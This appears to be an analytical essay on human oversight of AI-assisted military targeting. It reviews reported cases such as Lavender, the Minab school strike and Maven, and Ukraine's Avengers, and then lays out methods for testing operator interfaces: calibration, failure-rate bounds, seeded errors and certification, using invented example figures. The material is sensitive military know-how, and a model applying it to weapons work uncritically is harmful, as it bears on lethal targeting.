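In 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Lavender, an Israeli system, had marked people in Gaza as suspected militants for bombing. The magazine's sources, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. According to the summary of the report in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that Lavender was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

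The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that some kind of tool exists, but the claims about its error rate and the length of the reviews come only from unnamed sources.

If those claims are right, about 100 of every 1,000 people marked were not militants, and checking that a target was male would have caught almost none of the men among them. Showing reviewers "90%" probably wouldn't have helped, since the officers reportedly already knew about the errors. They would have needed the reason for each marking, an option to hold the name for more intelligence, and enough time. One person can review 1,000 names in under six hours at 20 seconds each, but needs about 167 hours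 at ten minutes each. A commander could make any interface ineffective by insisting on the faster pace.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) attributed the strike to a US "targeting error" and put the death toll at 175 or more. Keating put it at more than 150, mostly children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

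Much less is known about why it happened. In March, investigators began interviewing the service members involved, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress were still demanding the findings, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

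In September, Bloomberg described the unreleased review, citing officials involved in it. According to a summary in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. That headline overstates the evidence, because AI was only one of several causes the officials named.

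The AI is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control system made by Palantir. Keating, also citing Bloomberg, writes that Maven enabled the US military to strike 1,000 targets that day. That averages one every 86 seconds, though many teams presumably worked in parallel and may have prepared targets well in advance. There seems to be no public account of what the people who approved this target saw on their screens or how long they had.

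A success estimate for the missiles could have been high and accurate, as with the clinic that an analyst mistook for a command post. If old images were the cause, a more useful display would have shown the date of the latest image and given the operator the option to hold the target until someone obtained a new one. It is unclear whether anyone would have chosen to hold one target out of 1,000.

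Palantir has since upgraded Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation. This should help when the system already holds newer information that contradicts the old, but not when nobody has taken a newer picture. In that case, a label such as "re-checked" might make a stale target look safer to strike than it is. To avoid this, Maven would have to show what information it checked and how old that information was.

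### A false report about a Chinese ship

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. Its unnamed sources said that an analyst using AI had written an "entirely false" report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One source believed that the incident "almost started a war".

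Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, but the evidence isn't enough to show that. CNN didn't report how the analyst used AI, so nobody can tell whether the analyst ignored contrary evidence or had none. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

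The account doesn't involve an autonomous weapon or even a weapon's interface. Commanders could still call off the operation when they learned of the mistake, whereas the Patriot crews could do so only while their interceptors were in the air. Linking the report's conclusion to its original sources might have exposed the error sooner, depending on how the analyst made it.

### Target volume and tempo in Ukraine

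Ukraine's Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. People validate the targets and decide which to attack. At that rate, one person who did nothing else in a 40-hour week would have 12 seconds to review each asset, and ten people sharing the work would have two minutes. Ukrainian officials say Avengers is meant to filter information for people rather than replace their judgment. The article warns that exhausted analysts and commanders may end up approving whatever it recommends.

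That warning is plausible, but it comes from an opinion piece that quotes commanders and officials, not the people who validate the targets. The piece gives no figures for how long validators spend on each target or how often they refuse to approve one.

The article also describes Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. Octopus is much closer to an autonomous weapon than Avengers is. The case for it is that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptors act within set rules. It also endangers people less when the target has no crew, provided that it doesn't mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone. But Ukraine buys drones by the million, so an interceptor may meet many friendly aircraft for each enemy one, as Patriot did in 2003. The operator's most useful options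 would come before launch, such as choosing an area that friendly aircraft have left.

For systems like Avengers, The Cipher Brief recommends limiting how many priority alerts each person receives and showing confidence scores and reasons. A limit would at least give people more time, which the scores can't do. It also recommends treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign. But such a rate doesn't prove that operators have stopped checking, because they should approve nearly everything if the system is nearly always right.

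## How to test such an interface before fielding

Testers can identify which of an operator's approvals were mistakes because they know what each object in the test scenario really is. Nobody can tell this from a combat log. Before fielding, testers can check whether the displayed chance of success is accurate and whether people make better decisions with the display than without it. A display could easily pass one of these checks and fail the other.

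### Checking the number on the screen

Testers can run many live and simulated attacks, record the success estimate just before each one, and group the attacks by estimate. A reliability diagram plots the estimate for each group against the share of attacks that succeeded. If the display is calibrated, the points fall on a diagonal line. Here are invented results for 300 attacks:

| Estimate shown | Attacks | Successes | Share that succeeded |
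| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 120 | 102 | 85% |
| 80% | 100 | 79 | 79% |
| 60% | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 30% | 30 | 14 | 47% |

The display's average estimate was 78%, close to the drone's actual success rate of 75%. But attacks rated 95% likely to succeed failed 15% of the time instead of 5%, and operators are most likely to approve those attacks.

Testers can also calculate the Brier score for the whole set:

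Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of attacks, pᵢ is the estimate for attack i, and oᵢ is its outcome (1 or 0). The score here is 0.177, which means little by itself. A display that always showed the average, 75%, would score 0.186, so this one is only about 5% better.

Testers should also count how often the display gives no estimate. The display should withhold one when the drone meets something unfamiliar, but a manufacturer could also improve the display's Brier score by having it withhold estimates in every hard case.

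The overconfidence may come from one kind of terrain. Suppose that 80 of the 120 attacks rated 95% took place over open ground, and 76 of them (95%) succeeded. The other 40 took place among trees, and only 26 (65%) succeeded. If engineers corrected the display to show 85% everywhere, that figure would be too low over open ground and too high among trees.

Testers need to split the results by terrain, weather and target type. But four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and five types of target make 60 combinations, so a test of 300 attacks would have only five for each. If testers flag every combination whose results had less than a 5% chance of being that bad by luck, they should expect up to three false alarms. It's better to name the most worrying combinations before the test and concentrate the trials there. Testers would then have to weight the results by how common each condition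 will be in use, because the extra trials in worrying conditions would otherwise make the overall figures too pessimistic.

### Three hundred clean trials

A hundred trials without a mistake aren't enough to show that a drone picks the wrong vehicle in fewer than 1% of attacks. If the true rate were 1%, the drone would still make no mistakes in 100 trials about 37% of the time.

After n trials without a failure, testers can rule out with 95% confidence only the failure rates that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest failure rate they can't rule out, p, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p, this rate is roughly 3/n.

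| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1% from about 300 to about 475. A test team may instead fix the fault and restart the count, which is reasonable if the fix works. But a drone with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 trials by luck, and if the fixes do nothing, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Investigators should therefore see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

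The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred flights over one road on one sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300. Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical, and testers can check the simulator by repeating some of its missions with real drones, but the simulator and the test flights may both differ from war in the same way.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen questions whether peacetime tests of military AI show how it will perform in war. He cites the engineer David Woods on the gap between a demonstration under idealised conditions and "the real thing", and another writer, Lindsay, who calls AI "an economic product of peace". Schraagen concludes that drones tested in peacetime may not be robust enough for war. His main example, the failure of self-driving cars to arrive on schedule, is dated, since driverless taxis now carry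 paying passengers in several cities. But their developers had years to drive the same streets and learn from their failures, and nobody was changing the streets to fool them.

Part of the test should pit the drone against a separate team acting as the enemy. The team could study the drone, build decoys, jam the radio link and alter real targets, and keep adapting as the drone's developers respond. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires evidence that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries.

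### Putting operators in the test

The operators in the test should have the same training as the crews who will use the weapon, since cadets and civilians responded quite differently to the same wrong advice. The test also needs a comparison group. One sensible design would use four groups, which see the success estimate, the actionable options with their deadlines, both, or neither. If testers compared only "both" with "neither", they couldn't tell whether the estimate helped or any improvement came entirely from the countdown to the last safe abort.

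Every group should face the same cases, including some seeded errors, which are mistakes that testers deliberately place to see whether the operator catches them. For the loitering drone, the testers might stage these events:

| What testers stage | What a good operator does |
| --- | --- |
| The drone labels a milk tanker as a radar truck | Refuses, or asks for another look |
| A bus that the software hasn't detected appears during the dive | Aborts before the deadline |
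| The radio link fails during the dive | Warns troops near the road instead of relying on the abort button |
| The video freezes while the clock keeps running | Notices how old the picture is and holds fire |
| A decoy copies the radar's mast and heat signature | Looks for something the decoy lacks, and holds fire if still unsure |
| A real radar stands on an empty hillside, with a 40% estimate | Considers the attack instead of refusing because the number is low |

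The last row is there because an operator who refused every attack would do well on most of the others.

It's hard to decide how often errors should appear in the test. If the drone will be wrong once in 500 cases in service, a test at that rate needs 50,000 cases to produce 100 errors. If one case in ten is wrong, operators will learn to expect errors and will probably catch more of them than they would in the field. A reasonable compromise is to use many operators and give each one a long run of correct recommendations followed by a few errors. Each operator's response to the first error is probably the most realistic result, because the operator isn't yet suspicious. Even if all 60 operators in a test caught that error, by the 3/n rule as many as 5% of operators could still miss it.

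The workload has to be realistic too. An operator who does well with one request at a time in a quiet room may do much worse in the sixth hour of a shift, while listening to radio traffic and making decisions for two other drones. The deadlines should be based on the weapon's real link delays and flight times.

Banks face a similar problem with AI agents that propose transactions for people to approve. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest that software periodically insert an incorrect proposal, record whether the reviewer catches it, and block it either way. They would also measure how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. If reviewers approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would assign the agent to a higher tier of autonomy, even if its settings require human approval. By the same logic, an army could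 no longer describe its drones as needing human approval if its crews approved every attack by reflex.

The proposal is a working draft without trial results. Copying it on an armed drone in combat would be reckless. If the block failed, the test could kill someone, and even if the block worked, the test would distract the operator from real targets. For weapons, seeded errors should be used only in simulators and in exercises with unarmed drones.

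### An aid that raises accuracy while operators catch fewer errors

Suppose a trial covers 1,000 cases in which an operator must decide whether to attack, and an aid recommends the right decision in 900. The invented results are:

| Cases | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 on which the aid is right | 882 (98%) | 770 (86%) |
| 100 on which the aid is wrong | 60 (60%) | 80 (80%) |
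| All 1,000 | 942 (94.2%) | 850 (85%) |

Operators are much more accurate overall with the aid, but they miss twice as many of its errors. Students in Skitka's flight simulator study showed the same pattern.

The agreement rate, which is how often operators follow the aid, wouldn't show this. Operators here follow it in the 882 cases where both are right and the 40 where both are wrong, so the rate is 92.2%. An operator who overruled the aid at random in 7.8% of cases would have the same agreement rate, but would catch only about eight of the aid's 100 errors and be right 84% of the time. To measure appropriate reliance, testers have to report the cases where the aid is right separately from those where it is wrong, as the table does.

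#### What acceptance rule would notice

This interface passes if the army requires only that operators do better with the aid than without it. It fails if the army also requires aided operators to do at least as well as unaided operators on the cases the aid gets wrong, because aided operators catch 60% of the aid's errors and unaided operators get 80% of those cases right. To apply the second requirement, testers have to give the unaided group the cases the aid gets wrong.

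Whether the army should reject the interface depends on which mistakes are wrongful attacks, and the accuracy figures don't show this. Suppose all 100 of the aid's errors are civilian vehicles that it labels as targets, and every mistake in the other 900 cases is a radar truck that the operator lets go. The aid then doubles the number of wrongful attacks from 20 to 40, while missed radar trucks fall from 130 to 18. But if half of each group's mistakes are wrongful attacks, the aid reduces wrongful attacks from 75 to 29, and rejecting it would lead to more deaths.

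An acceptance rule should therefore first require that wrongful attacks be no more common with the new interface than with the old one. A minimum catch rate is still a useful safeguard because every drone with the same software may make the same mistake about the same model of tanker, whereas people's mistakes are often scattered. An enemy who discovers the shared mistake can also make it more common. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, the aid would make operators less accurate overall once it was wrong in more than about 38% of cases. The aid might be wrong that often in a valley full of decoys, even though that rate would be high for a whole war.

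Good results elsewhere shouldn't compensate for failing either requirement. Hsu and colleagues call such pass-or-fail conditions "floors" and would deny their certificate to an agent that failed a safety floor, even if its average performance was high.

A test needs enough errors to show whether operators catch the required minimum share of them. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" in the catch rate may have had too few errors to detect one. About 80 error cases per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. If the aid actually makes no difference to the catch rate, showing that it lowers the rate by no more than ten percentage points takes about 200 error cases per group, and showing a drop of no more than five takes about 800. These numbers assume independent decisions, so a test needs more cases if each operator judges several.

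#### Whether to change the screen or the training

Signal detection theory can help explain why operators miss errors. It separates sensitivity, which is how well people tell two kinds of case apart, from bias, which is how readily they give one answer rather than the other. Here, the two kinds of case are wrong and right recommendations:

sensitivity = z(share of wrong recommendations overruled) − z(share of right ones overruled)

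bias = −½ × [z(share of wrong ones overruled) + z(share of right ones overruled)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher bias means more reluctance to overrule the aid. When operators work without the aid, testers count a decision as overruling it if the aid would have recommended the opposite.

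With the aid, operators overrule 60% of wrong recommendations and 2% of right ones, for a sensitivity of 2.3 and a bias of 0.9. Without it, they overrule 80% of wrong recommendations and 14% of right ones, for a sensitivity of 1.9 and a bias of 0.1. The aided operators are better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but they catch fewer errors because they are much more reluctant to disagree.

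This suggests changing the training or incentives before redesigning the screen. If the aided operators kept the same sensitivity but disagreed often enough to catch 80% of the errors, they would also overrule about 7% of the correct recommendations. Their overall accuracy would be about 92%, still well above the 85% without the aid. If their sensitivity had fallen, encouraging them to disagree would mostly have produced more wrong refusals, and they would have needed a better picture or explanation instead. The calculation assumes that operators' impressions follow bell curves of equal width, so it is only a guide to what to try next, and the new training would need its own trial.

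#### Time, awareness and workload

Testers should compare each decision with the deadline for carrying it out. If the last safe abort is at seven seconds and an operator correctly decides to abort at eight, the drone still hits the bus. The average decision time can hide late decisions because very quick ones offset them. The share of decisions that were both correct and in time is a better measure.

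A common test of situation awareness is to pause the simulator without warning, blank the screen and ask the operator questions. For the drone, these could include where the nearest civilian vehicle is, how old the picture is and whether an abort would still work. An operator who approves a lawful attack but can't answer these questions may just have been lucky. The pauses interrupt the task, so it's best to measure decision time in separate runs.

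Researchers often measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate the mental demand, time pressure, effort and other aspects of a task they have just done. The ratings can give early warning of a decline in accuracy. Two displays may produce equally accurate decisions in a two-hour test, but if operators find one exhausting, their accuracy with it may not last a whole shift.

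### Attempts to measure control itself

The measures so far cover performance, while the diplomatic debate is about meaningful human control. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has tried to turn that idea into something designers can test. van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, propose three measures:

| Measure | What it asks | How to find out |
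| --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced control | Did people feel in control? | Questionnaires and interviews |
| Moral ability | Did they have the expertise, time and awareness to make the right decisions? | For operators, check whether the controls and displays gave them enough information |
| Values evaluation | Did the team's behaviour match their moral values? | Ask them afterwards whether the decisions were ethically appropriate |

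The TNO researchers tried out parts of their method with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats. They had to search for victims and possible attackers with the help of dog-shaped robots. The robots carried no weapons, because the Dutch defence ministry didn't envisage arming them. The scenarios included robots out of sight and a lost network connection. A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop about their values.

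The soldiers said they felt less in control when they didn't know what an unseen robot was doing. They also found it hard to be sure that a robot in view wasn't hostile. Several thought human control was important but didn't want to approve many of a robot's actions. In the workshop, they pointed out that a camera 70 centimetres above the ground could miss victims whom a standing person would see. The researchers used some of these comments to write requirements for the next design, such as better information about where the robots were and what they were doing.

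This is a good way to discover early what a design lacks, and it costs less than redesigning a finished weapon. It can't show that people have control. The trial had no comparison group and didn't count the errors caught, and the eight soldiers might think differently of a real robot than of the one they imagined. Feeling in control can also be misleading, since an operator whose abort button doesn't work may feel fully in control until they press it. Asking soldiers afterwards whether a decision was appropriate leaves out the people on the road, although van Diggelen and colleagues recommend including representatives of civilians when designers analyse the moral risks. Moral ability is the most useful of the three measures for a weapon, because testers can check it against deadlines and freeze-screen questions.

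There is no agreed standard for testing these interfaces. A NATO symposium on human control in information warfare concluded that researchers still needed to "develop robust evaluation metrics" for such control.

#### A score for human control

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, whose scoring of abort controls came up earlier, goes further and reduces human control to a single number. It scores a state's control over a weapon from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and adds up the scores with these weights:

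| Dimension | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding the system | 0.25 |
| Predicting its actions | 0.25 |
| Overriding it | 0.30 |
| Time to intervene | 0.10 |
| Auditing its decisions afterwards | 0.10 |

A single score would let buyers compare very different weapons, and the published scale would at least require them to justify each mark. But there is no evidence that these are the right weights. The paper calls them "illustrative, not fitted" and reports no published study that asked experts for relative weights on these dimensions. It describes how a panel of 8 to 15 experts could set them, but nobody has convened one.

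A weighted sum also lets a high score in one dimension offset a low score in another. For a target with an 85% chance of being civilian, the paper sets the passing total at 0.875. A weapon that scores 0.60 on override and perfectly on everything else has a total of 0.88 and passes, even though the paper's own reference system needs about 0.93 on override. The paper acknowledges this and says that assessors must check each dimension as well as the total, but the total adds little once each dimension has its own minimum.

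As a partial check, the researchers had three instances of a language model score the same 12 cases. Their scores were close, so the scoring instructions seem fairly clear. But they scored the paper's one passing example, a hypothetical defensive system, between 0.80 and 0.82 instead of 0.91, and it no longer passed. The 11 real cyber operations failed under both sets of scores. The method may therefore work for spotting very weak control, but it isn't reliable enough to use for approving a weapon.

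### Certifying the weapon instead

Mary Cummings, who ran the Tomahawk retargeting experiment, argues in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that people should demand "meaningful human certification" rather than human control. Cummings flew fighters for the US Navy before becoming a professor of robotics, and she begins her case with how badly people perform in combat. In 1994, US fighter pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident. In her view, people who have a few seconds and too much information when making a lethal decision are very far from having meaningful control.

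She wants senior decision makers to certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions it remains so. Engineers and the military would test the weapon rigorously and certify that it identifies targets, responds to unexpected events and obeys the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk missile already meets this standard for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. If a weapon could someday meet it for moving targets, she believes armed forces would be obliged to use it. She also wants the United States to stop shielding weapon manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents, so that those who certify a weapon have something to lose.

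Her strongest argument is that control in the last seconds may be mostly nominal. If an operator can't judge an attack in six seconds, pressing "approve" doesn't protect anyone, whereas months of testing before launch might.

Certification depends on tests that may not exist. Cummings herself writes that engineers "do not know how to test these systems for possible errors", whether the system does the wrong thing or fails to act. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2019, but better average performance doesn't show which unfamiliar scenes a system will misread. The 3/n rule can bound the failure rate only under conditions like those in the test.

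A weapon should have to beat the best combination of person and machine that the army could field, on both average accuracy and wrongful attacks. Comparing it only with unaided humans can also mislead. In the invented trial, the aid alone was right 90% of the time and unaided operators 85%, so the aid would pass a test of average accuracy and an army might remove the operators. But operators working with the aid were right 94.2% of the time.

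Certification before launch also does not cover what changes after launch. In the Technology and Society article, Cummings discusses the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three Chinese journalists. The bomb hit the coordinates it was given, but they were wrong. She accepts that people make such mistakes when they choose targets, but argues that it is at least clear who is accountable. She also hopes that future weapons will detect a child in the final seconds and turn away. Until they can do so reliably, someone has to watch for children whenever there would still be time to act.

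Certification and operator interfaces can complement each other. A certificate states the conditions under which a weapon works, and an interface can warn the operator when the weapon is leaving those conditions. TNO's researchers give the example of the Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun that shoots down missiles. Its users restrict its automatic mode to a well-defined setting, firing at fast incoming missiles over open water, where falling debris does less harm. The limits are harder to define for a loitering drone over a road, so its operator needs more help to see when the drone has crossed them.

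### Who decides that the tests are good enough

A state may have to review whether the drone is lawful before fielding it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

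If a weapon is acceptable only because operators will catch some of its errors, reviewers need to know what share the operators catch. A lawyer who saw only "94.2% correct" in the invented trial wouldn't know whether wrongful attacks had doubled or fallen by more than half. The review should also cover the interface operators used in the test, because they might catch more or fewer errors with a different one.

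Outsiders can rarely check how such an interface was tested. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. It proposes that review panels include an independent expert in AI governance, and that states deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon being ready for use. Governments would presumably object that the findings could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. The deadline is also too late, because an army could use the weapon for nearly three months before the ICRC received the findings.

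Independence also matters for the trials. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between banks that describe their own controls, banks that test them, and banks that have an independent assessor test them. To compare banks, they suggest a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time, so that developers can't tune their software to the test. A weapon's developer could similarly learn which decoys the testers own and tune the software to those.

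In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Congress created in 1983, provides much of the independent judgment. The armed services run most operational trials, and the office assesses whether the trials were adequate and reports the results to Congress. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

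Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. In his memo, he cited an internal review that had found redundant functions. Some probably were redundant, and the services can still test well. But a service that wants a drone quickly has a reason to accept a trial with impressive average accuracy and 12 seeded errors, and fewer people outside the service now have the job of asking about the errors.

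### Updates and use in the field

A test result applies to the version of the software that took the test. If 300 clean trials take two months and the manufacturer changes the target-recognition model every month, the army never has a current result. Hsu and colleagues recommend listing in advance which changes void a result, which require a partial retest and which make no difference. For the drone, the list might include:

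| Change | Tests to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New target-recognition model | Calibration, clean trials and seeded errors |
| New radio | Link delays, abort deadlines and lost-link drills |
| New wording or colours on the screen | Operator trials |
| Deployment to a new region | Calibration and seeded errors with local vehicles, terrain and decoys |

A more accurate model can make crews worse at catching errors. Suppose the old model confused radar trucks with cranes, and crews learned to look for cranes. The new model makes fewer mistakes but confuses radar trucks with fire engines. Until crews learn this, they will keep looking for cranes and may miss the fire engines, so retesting the new model without crews isn't enough.

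Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after a system changes, to confirm that its critical safety features still work. This is hard in wartime, because the update may be meant to counter a new decoy that operators are already wasting drones on. A commander might reasonably accept a partly tested update in that case, but the interface should stop showing a success estimate based on the old version's trials.

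Testing also has to continue once the drone is in use. AutoPractices, a toolkit of best practices for keeping human agency over military AI, lists testing as the fourth of nine stages, the last of which is "Review, reuse, and/or retire". The simplest check is to compare success estimates with outcomes. If the display shows 95% and four of the first 20 attacks fail, the army should suspect the display, since four or more failures would occur less than 2% of the time if the estimates were right. Crews can also repeat the seeded-error exercises every few months to check whether their catch rate has fallen since the original trial.

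Field records are more misleading than test results because they mostly show what happened after an approval. If an operator refuses to attack a vehicle, it drives away and nobody learns what it was. Even after an attack, a burnt-out truck may be hard to identify, and the unit that destroyed it has a reason to report that it was a radar truck. An army could have people outside the unit examine a sample of strikes, and send a surveillance drone to follow some of the vehicles that operators refused to attack until it can tell whether they were radar trucks or milk tankers.
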